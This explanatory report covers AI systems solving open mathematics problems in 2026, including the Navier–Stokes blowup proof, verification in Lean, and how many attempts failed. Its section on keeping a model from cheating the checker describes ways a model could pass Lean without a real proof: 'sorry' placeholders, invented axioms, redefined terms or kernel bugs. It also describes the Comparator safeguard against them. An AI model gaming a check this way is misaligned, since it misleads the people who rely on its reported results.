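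By October 2026, leading agents could solve nearly every problem in a comparable test of theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists, who could typically do one in their own field within a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 49 correctly with web search and 46 without it. With search, each problem cost under $3 on average.

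Most of the problems were variations on published work. One was to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional setting. A paper contained a similar calculation in five dimensions. To solve the new problem, an agent had to understand the terse question, adapt the paper's equations, and solve them numerically without losing accuracy at points where they break down. The problem took one of the paper's authors about a day.

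The team turned every answer into hard-to-guess numbers, so the score didn't depend on how convincing a solution looked. After the final runs, the team found that two questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so its grading key allows for the different choices the agents made.

Chandra and colleagues knew of no public answer to any of the problems when they ran the test. But they could not rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Scores fell only slightly without web search, but the agents may still have relied on the literature, since the team thinks the leading models have memorised much of it.

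### What unpublished problems cannot show

A model that solves a problem whose solution is known but unpublished has done more than look up an answer, but it has not gone beyond what people can do, because somebody has already solved the problem. The shortest time a person took to solve it is only an upper limit on how hard it is for people, since another specialist might have been quicker.

The way these problems were selected also makes them easier than open problems. First Proof's organisers chose problems that had proofs of at most five pages in the first round and eight in the second. A team working on an open problem doesn't know whether a short proof exists, or whether the statement is true. People had also chosen and formulated every question. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics despite their near-perfect scores.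 They add that a precise calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory and decided what to calculate.

An open problem avoids this limit because nobody has a complete solution that could leak. But the tester no longer controls what material the model has had access to, and partial solutions may be circulating. Both conditions applied to the Navier–Stokes problem.

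### The Navier–Stokes equations and blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side gives the forces on it. The pressure term pushes the parcel towards lower pressure. The next term is viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in velocity, and ν measures its strength. The last term, f, is any external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations.

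In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always continue to do so. The alternative is finite-time blowup, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit as a certain moment approaches, although the total energy stays finite. A proof of any one of four statements settles the official problem. Statements A and B are that motion without an external force always stays smooth, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Statements C and D are that blowup can occur in these same two settings, with a smooth external force allowed.

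OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it within a limited region, and its speed becomes unbounded at time 1. The proof works for every positive viscosity. It leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up without an external force.

Allowing a force may seem to make the problem trivial, because one can choose any motion and define f as whatever force would produce it. But f has to stay smooth. A much simpler equation for a single speed shows the difficulty:

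du/dt = u² + f.

The speed u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Both du/dt and u² equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel exactly and f = 0, even though each term becomes infinite. If the equation were only du/dt = f, the same motion would need an infinite force. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the terms of the Navier–Stokes equations cancel in this way, leaving a smooth force.

The flow they found is a vortex that spirals inwards while fluid escapes along its axis. Each time the time left before the speed becomes infinite falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius shrinks about tenfold, its volume shrinks about a thousandfold, and the speed rises about tenfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls about tenfold.

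The vortex alone would need an external force that becomes infinite between this core and the calmer fluid outside. The proof therefore adds rings of small, rapidly varying pulses on ever finer scales. These pulses carry momentum through the fluid and cancel the infinite part of the force.

### The human work behind the result

The idea of using a force came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for blowup, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method in his 2021 dissertation that needed no computer, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts. The method produces a blowup by stacking infinitely many smooth layers of flow. By 2023 the pair had used it to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations. But the forces for the separate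 layers added up to one that was not smooth, so the method could not yet settle the Millennium problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, set out to make the force smooth. They worked on it for almost a year with several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and the models in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They made the breakthrough on 15 August 2026, and a week later they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, which they released on 7 September. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but had not finished verifying it.

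According to Forkast, Terence Tao called their work remarkable and saw no fundamental obstacle to extending it to the full Navier–Stokes equations. Specialists might therefore have reached the Millennium result fairly soon without OpenAI, and anyone who learned in August what the two had done would have had a valuable hint.

### OpenAI's run of 10,000 agents

OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and it responded to the rumour by setting the model to work on all the open Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on answers A and B and others on C and D.

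The company also gave the agents some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had proved blowup for the Euler equations with no external force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

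On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

### Buckmaster's question and OpenAI's reply

Buckmaster was suspicious of the timing and the method. He knew of hardly anyone else trying to reach the Millennium result with a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also been putting all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. The company told him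 that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and received no answer.

OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. De-identified data could still contain the pair's mathematics, so the reply leaves open whether their work was used in training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

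The dates don't rule out a leak either. The pair made their breakthrough 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, so their sessions could in principle have been in its training data.

### Comparing the two groups' results

The results overlap less than the dispute might suggest:

| | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Blowup with a smooth force | Blowup with no force |
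| Navier–Stokes equations | Unverified proof for an easier version | Blowup with a smooth force |
| Time taken | Almost a year | 88 hours, including about 50 on Euler |

OpenAI's result on the Euler equations is the stronger one, because its fluid blows up without outside help. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reached this result by a completely different method from the pair's. But the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

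Much of that similarity could come from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which both groups could read. OpenAI's proof also differs from the Madrid pair's method, in which the stacked layers together create the blowup. In OpenAI's proof, a single shrinking vortex creates it, and the finer pulses cancel the infinite part of the force. Even so, Quanta Magazine judged that both groups had relied heavily on the Madrid pair. One version of OpenAI's paper does not mention the pair in its history of the problem, although Popular AI reported that the paper did acknowledge their work. A missing citation would not show that the agents had never read a source, as First Proof's Möbius problem shows.

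### Copying, a hint or independent discovery

The agents cannot have copied the whole proof from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations. They could at most have taken the step that makes the force smooth. To find out whether they did, an outside investigator would need to search the model's training data and the stored copy of the internet for the pair's sessions, and check whether the pair's account settings allowed training. The investigator could also compare the agents' early messages with the pair's drafts for shared notation or unusual choices, since the reused labels revealed the source of the Möbius proofs.

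A hint is harder to rule out, because it can be a single sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where knowing that a flaw exists can be enough for agents to find it. The rumour was wrong, since nobody had yet solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it still led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars looking for a solution. A rumour that the successful approach used a smooth force would have helped much more. OpenAI says it started on every open Millennium problem and tried all four versions of Navier–Stokes, which gives some reason to doubt that it had heard this by 1 September.

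Dated records could test that account if they covered what OpenAI's staff heard, every prompt they gave the agents, and how many agents were working on each version of the problem. If staff moved agents to versions C and D before the agents already working on them had made any progress, outside information would be a likely reason. If the agents' messages showed progress before the move, a hint would be a less likely explanation. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, but no one could tell from the prompts alone what the people writing them had heard.

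The discovery was independent if the agents found the missing step without information from the pair, even if they used published papers. The agents' messages could support this by showing the idea develop through failed attempts. A stronger test would repeat the run with a copy of the internet from before 15 August and equal effort on all four versions of the problem. It would have to use the same version of the model, because any model trained since September may have read the published proofs. Success would show that the agents did not need a rumour about the method. It would not rule out help from the Codex sessions unless OpenAI also trained a version of the model without those sessions.

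On the public evidence, the agents most likely built on the published ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and found the rest themselves, in a search prompted by a rumour. The uncertainty about the Codex sessions matters much more for who deserves credit for making the force smooth than for whether the agents went beyond recall. Even with the pair's drafts, the agents would still have had to extend the argument to a fluid with full viscosity, which nobody had done.

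## Checking correctness and counting failures

A model that tries thousands of hard problems writes thousands of wrong proofs, and many of them look right. Suppose it tries 4,000 problems and solves 5% of them, or 200. If the people checking its work wrongly accept only 1% of the other 3,800 answers, they let through 38 false proofs, and 16% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If they wrongly accept 5%, about half are wrong. The lower the success rate, the stricter the check has to be, which is why so many of the disputed results come with proofs in Lean.

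### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, both written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Nobody has to read the proof, which can be very long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines in Lean. But a person still has to read the statement, because the kernel can't check whether it matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

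Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The example states this for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A model that was free to prove or disprove it could then "disprove Fermat's Last Theorem" in one line.

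Something similar happened with problem 978 on the Erdős list. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind library of problems stated in Lean, recounts that several attempts to formalise the problem showed the original wording to be incomplete. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k. The question was whether infinitely many of its values are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to that power divides them. For k = 5, take

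f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8,

which doesn't factor into simpler polynomials. Five consecutive numbers include at least two even ones in a row, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is always a multiple of 8. Every value of f is then a multiple of 2³, and none is free of cubes. The answer to the question as worded is a trivial "no". The corrected version excludes polynomials of this kind.

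Contributors to the library have fixed 291 wrongly formalised statements. An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found 14 that did not match the intended mathematics. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. A model will solve the easy statements first, so even a small share of weakened ones can account for many of its apparent successes. Suppose 3% of 353 open problems had statements that were too easy by mistake. A model that solved all of those and 2.5% of the rest would have about 11 false successes and nine real ones. The library's maintainers therefore inspect every solution to an open problem by hand.

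It helps if somebody else wrote the statement before the model found the proof. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI used the statement already in the library and changed only technical details such as notation, so it could not have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

How much a person has to read to check a statement varies enormously. The October release included a proof that a strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement of this result takes nine lines. The statement uses the standard definition from Mathlib, a library that human experts check. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library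 that AI wrote. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false.

Lean may also have checked less than a paper claims. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim infinitely many, which that proof does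 not establish.

### Keeping a model from cheating the checker

A model rewarded for passing a check may find a way to pass without a proof. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that can replace a missing proof. A file can also declare the desired result as a new axiom, or redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against all of these. It compiles the model's file in isolation, compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

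The kernel could contain an error. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, though a model would have to find and exploit such a bug to benefit from it. A more common problem is that a proof can be too large to check easily. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Until an outsider has compiled the code, readers have to trust the developer's claim that Lean accepts it.

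### Why the number of attempts matters

Correct proofs can still mislead readers about a model's ability if nobody knows how many problems it failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes this point by calling announced solutions a numerator without a denominator.

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of results that each made progress on a long-standing problem. It said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At $2,000 per problem, ten solutions from 20 problems would mean a success rate of 50% and a cost of about $4,000 per solution, while ten from 2,000 would mean 0.5% and about $400,000.

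A success is also weaker evidence against recall if the problem was chosen afterwards. Suppose that a model can only recall solutions, and that any given problem has a 0.2% chance of having a forgotten solution that the model can reproduce. If the model tries 4,000 problems, it will solve about eight on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is over 99.9%. The chance that it solves ten or more, enough for a company to announce ten successes, is about 28%. If the company had named those ten problems beforehand, the chance of solving all of them by recall would be 0.002¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁷.

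The 0.2% figure is probably much too high for OpenAI's ten problems. OpenAI said that no one had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade, and specialists would probably have noticed a solution. So the August results are good evidence that the model can solve some hard problems, but almost no evidence of how often it succeeds.

### Formal proof search on two lists of problems

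Google DeepMind also reported its failures in May 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements from the Erdős list and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. The agent keeps a collection of proof sketches in Lean, with gaps marked "sorry". Some copies of a language model revise the sketches and others rank them to decide which to develop, while a specialised prover works on single gaps. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the checker.

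The agent resolved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements (2.5%) and 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures (8.9%). Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If that figure covers every problem attempted, then at an assumed $300 each, the Erdős run cost $105,900, or about $11,800 per success.

For the OEIS conjectures, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, passes on the team's estimate of about $10 per solved conjecture and up to $50 for the hardest. Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models with a few simple tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, also at about $10 each. But $10 is what a successful attempt had cost by the time it succeeded. The failures usually ran to the $50 limit, so a fairer figure is

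(147 × $10 + 345 × $50) ÷ 147 ≈ $127.

That is still cheap for a theorem, though it is almost 13 times the advertised price. If each of AlphaProof Nexus's 448 failures also cost $50, the same calculation gives about $520.

The two success rates are not directly comparable because the lists differ in difficulty. The OEIS list began as 2,649 open conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model to select 500 that were interesting but not famous and suited to automated proof, then dropped eight for technical reasons. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the final set. For 47%, the database entry on the sequence lists no links or references, which suggests that few people had tried to prove the conjecture. A rate of 8.9%, or even 30%, on such a list is weak evidence of how an agent would do on problems on which specialists have spent years. But the selection took place before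 the agent ran, so nobody could tailor it to the results.

The nine Erdős successes are nine Lean statements, which cover only seven problems because the library splits some problems into parts and adds variants. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent clearly resolved four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846). Bloom's site also marks problem 741 as solved, but the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third. It settled two of three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138. The agent therefore answered four or five of Erdős's questions, depending on whether problem 741 is counted.

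Errors in the formal statements could have inflated the OEIS figures. People reviewed all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions and found no wrongly formalised statement. Adamczewski did not check the statements of the additional conjectures that the ordinary models solved, and thinks some are probably wrong. He did run Claude Opus 4.8's proofs through Comparator. It rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two solutions that another checker had wrongly rejected, which lowered the total from 147 to 144.

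### Epoch AI's lists of open problems

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled a list of unsolved problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says one purpose of the list is to supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results in mathematics. Each problem has a verifier, a program written for that problem to check proposed solutions, so a solution must be an object that is hard to find but easy to test.

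One of them is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 2 can have the rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which agree in the first place and differ in the second. A verifier for order 668 has to compare 668 × 667 ÷ 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer almost no time. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

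Epoch AI expanded its list to 50 problems in July 2026 and removed two whose verifiers might have missed correct solutions. It removed others because a solution would not have been notable enough, in one case after an AI had produced one. Until September, it counted any problem that people and AI solved together as solved by humans, but since then it has labeled some of these "human + AI". A score from this list can therefore rise or fall without any change in what models can do, so it should be reported with its date and the labels it includes.

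The maximum possible score is also below 100%. Some problems require finding an object that may not exist, and a verifier can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form, so a perfect solver might solve only 30 to 45 problems on a list of 50.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by requiring a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. From the 652 problems still open on his site, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, an offline library of older papers, and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

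The successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Adding 66 failures at $300 each brings the cost per solution to about $10,000. The model also disproved problem 1 during this run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom had based the limit on the prices of an earlier model, and GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much, but they still left that solution out of the score. A team is more likely to make such a decision against its own interest when it has fixed the rules beforehand.

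Problem 1, from 1931, may be Erdős's oldest open question. It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two have this property. For example, selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16 different sums, and the largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough n, the largest number can be as small a share of 2ⁿ as one likes.

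Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts, some with larger budgets. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. All 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures failed. The model was almost sure to solve a few problems and had little chance with most, so a 3% score does not mean a 3% chance on any given problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

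These scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks standard results that the proof needs.

### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's largest release consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped under 372 problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If any progress counts as success, the success rate is about 9.3% (372 ÷ 4,000). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions of special cases for another 27% (about 100). Counting only full solutions, the rate is about 5.9%, or one problem in 17.

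According to the Xena post, 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Neither figure is the share of main theorems that Lean has confirmed. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the Xena post lists about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252. One of the 38 is from a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, and the corollary is an impressive result in itself. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to the Xena post, such checks were still unfinished for many of the papers in November,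 though its author had no reason to expect them to fail.

Papers without Lean proofs carry more risk. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Seventeen faults is a small number for 722 manuscripts, but people had only four days to find them. Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to work through the material.

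The sign error also shows why the papers shouldn't be treated as 722 independent results. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A Lean proof of the final theorem removes this problem only if it also proves the results the theorem depends on, instead of assuming them.

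According to OpenAI, almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, and each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost about as much, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. These figures are only a rough guide, because the failed attempts may have run longer. The result on the Riemann zeta function came from a different procedure and presumably cost far more.

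OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Those ten also have summaries of the model's attempts, which Leech and colleagues object to calling "reasoning traces". For the other 362 problems, outsiders can check the proof but not how the model arrived at it. A Lean certificate is equally valid without the prompt, but the missing records make it harder to check for leaked or recalled solutions.

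### How much a low success rate can prove

Even a 5.9% success rate for a model working on open problems can be strong evidence that it can solve problems beyond human knowledge, but only if the successes are hard to explain in any other way.

The number of successes doesn't by itself show that a model went beyond human knowledge, because it may have recalled existing solutions. AI literature searches have helped reclassify about 100 problems on the Erdős list as solved. If forgotten solutions were equally common among OpenAI's 4,000 problems, there could be more than 234 of them, and a model could in principle have produced every full solution by recall alone. This is unlikely, because the model would have to find nearly all of the forgotten solutions, but it isn't absurd if the problems are obscure.

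Recall of forgotten solutions is much harder to believe as an explanation for well-known problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the release's apparent proofs among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a ranking made by AI systems. If 5% of those 500 had a forgotten solution, which is a generous assumption, and the model could recall all of them, it would have solved about 25. Counting only proofs with a complete Lean certificate would leave about 38 of the 90, if the share is 42% as in the release as a whole. Even under the 5% assumption, a model that only recalled solutions would reach 38 less than 1% of the time. If a more realistic 0.2% of the problems had forgotten solutions, it would have solved about one. The roughly 410 problems on the ranking that the release did not solve hardly affect this comparison, because failures are common whether or not a model can do research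 on problems this hard.

The comparison holds only if the proofs are right and whoever made the ranking ignored which problems the model had solved. If someone had chosen the 500 after seeing the results, the 90 would mean very little. If half of the 90 proofs were false, or proved something weaker than the original problem, the remaining 45 would still be far more than recall could explain at 0.2%, but hardly more than the 40 that a pessimist would predict at 8%.

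The failures matter much more to someone deciding whether to use the model. A mathematician with one problem of this kind should expect the model to fail. At a success rate of about 6% per problem, the mathematician would need to try about 12 different problems to have an even chance of getting one full solution. Running the model again on the same problem may help much less, as the 172 failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures suggest.

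## Judging how new the idea is

A model can prove an open conjecture, without recall or leaks, by an argument that any specialist would find routine. To judge how original an argument is, mathematicians look mainly at five things, each of which can mislead:

- Earlier use on the problem: if nobody had applied the method to the problem before, the solver at least had to see the connection. But that may have been easy. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 652, for example, follows directly from a published theorem.
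- Distance of the source: an idea from a remote field is usually hard to find, because few people know both fields. This is less of an obstacle for a model that has read about both.
- Conflict with expectation: an answer that contradicts expert opinion can't have come from repeating it. But experts may never have examined the belief closely, and a system that tries to prove or disprove thousands of conjectures will overturn some of them.
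- Earlier attempts by the same route: if specialists tried the approach and got stuck, the missing step was probably hard. People rarely publish failed attempts, though, so an approach can look untried when it isn't. If nobody did try it, the age of the problem overstates its difficulty.
- Use by others: a method that solves further problems is more than a trick. But this can take years to become clear, and the number of follow-up papers also depends on how famous the result is and on how many of them AI systems write.

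The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026, is a good case for applying these criteria. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and published signed opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because each point not on the edge has four neighbours one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

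Erdős did better by taking a longer distance as the unit. Going a steps across and b steps up from a grid point leads to another point at distance √(a² + b²). Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and each of these sums allows eight directions, every point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the whole grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives each of these points 16 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. The best distances come from multiplying primes that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4:

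| Distance before shrinking | Neighbours per point |
|---|---|
| √5 | 8 |
| √(5 × 13) = √65 | 16 |
| √(5 × 13 × 17) = √1,105 | 32 |

Each further prime doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, so each doubling requires a bigger expansion of the grid than the last. Erdős showed that this method gives at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c > 0. The term c/log log n falls towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. More precisely, for any fixed ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

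### How number theory beats the grid

The model disproved the conjecture by generalising the grid. One can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Some primes factorise in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

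Each prime offers a choice of two factors, which is why each prime doubles the number of neighbours.

Number fields are larger number systems built by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The numbers a + bi belong to a field of degree 2, in which a prime such as 5 splits into one pair of factors. In some fields of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits into f pairs, so choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations from a single prime. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field, while the model used fields of higher and higher degree with the same primes.

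The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in 2f dimensions. The construction takes a bounded piece of this grid and projects it onto a plane. In the type of field the model used, a number with absolute value 1 in one such projection has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding one of these numbers to a point in the piece therefore moves it only a short distance in every direction, so it usually stays within the piece. The projections of the old and new points are exactly one unit apart.

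Both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point grow exponentially with f. In an invented example, raising f by 1 multiplies the points by 1,000 and the neighbours of each point by 2. Then n = 1,000^f, and each point has

2^f ≈ (1,000^0.1)^f = n^0.1

neighbours, which makes about n^1.1 pairs in all. The true power is far closer to 1, but any fixed power above 1 disproves the conjecture.

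The hard part is making the number of neighbours grow fast enough. In a larger field, a prime often factors into ideals, which are more abstract than numbers and fall into classes. Only combinations from the same class yield actual numbers, so too many classes would cancel the gain. The whole numbers of the field could also lie too far apart for enough of them to fit into the piece.

Existing theorems deal with both problems. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields in which neither grows out of control. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later found how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of such a sequence. The step that sorts combinations into classes resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published for a different purpose. Mathematicians had also counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field, but Alon and colleagues identify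 letting the degree grow without limit as a new ingredient.

### The size of the gain

OpenAI's proof showed that some ε > 0 works but didn't give its value. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives ε ≈ 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the factor n^ε to reach 2. Sawin (2026) then raised ε to 0.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, which makes the exponent about 1.014. The extra factor n^0.014 is about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points.

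These factors compare n^1.014 with n, not with Erdős's grid, which does much better at such sizes. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid with √1,105 as the unit has about 15 million pairs, while n^1.014 gives 1.2 million. The new construction must eventually give more pairs than the grid, because the exponent in the grid's count falls towards 1 as n grows, but a rough estimate puts the crossover where n has around 10²¹ digits. Sawin's theorem also leaves a constant factor unspecified and covers only some values of n, though these include arbitrarily large ones. The disproof answers a question about growth and doesn't help find a good arrangement of a million points.

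Sawin's improvements rarely made the argument much more complicated. For instance, the model's proof required certain primes to split completely, but it is enough to limit how far they fall short of this. The proved upper bound still allows an ε of up to 1/3, almost 24 times Sawin's value.

### How experts judged the disproof

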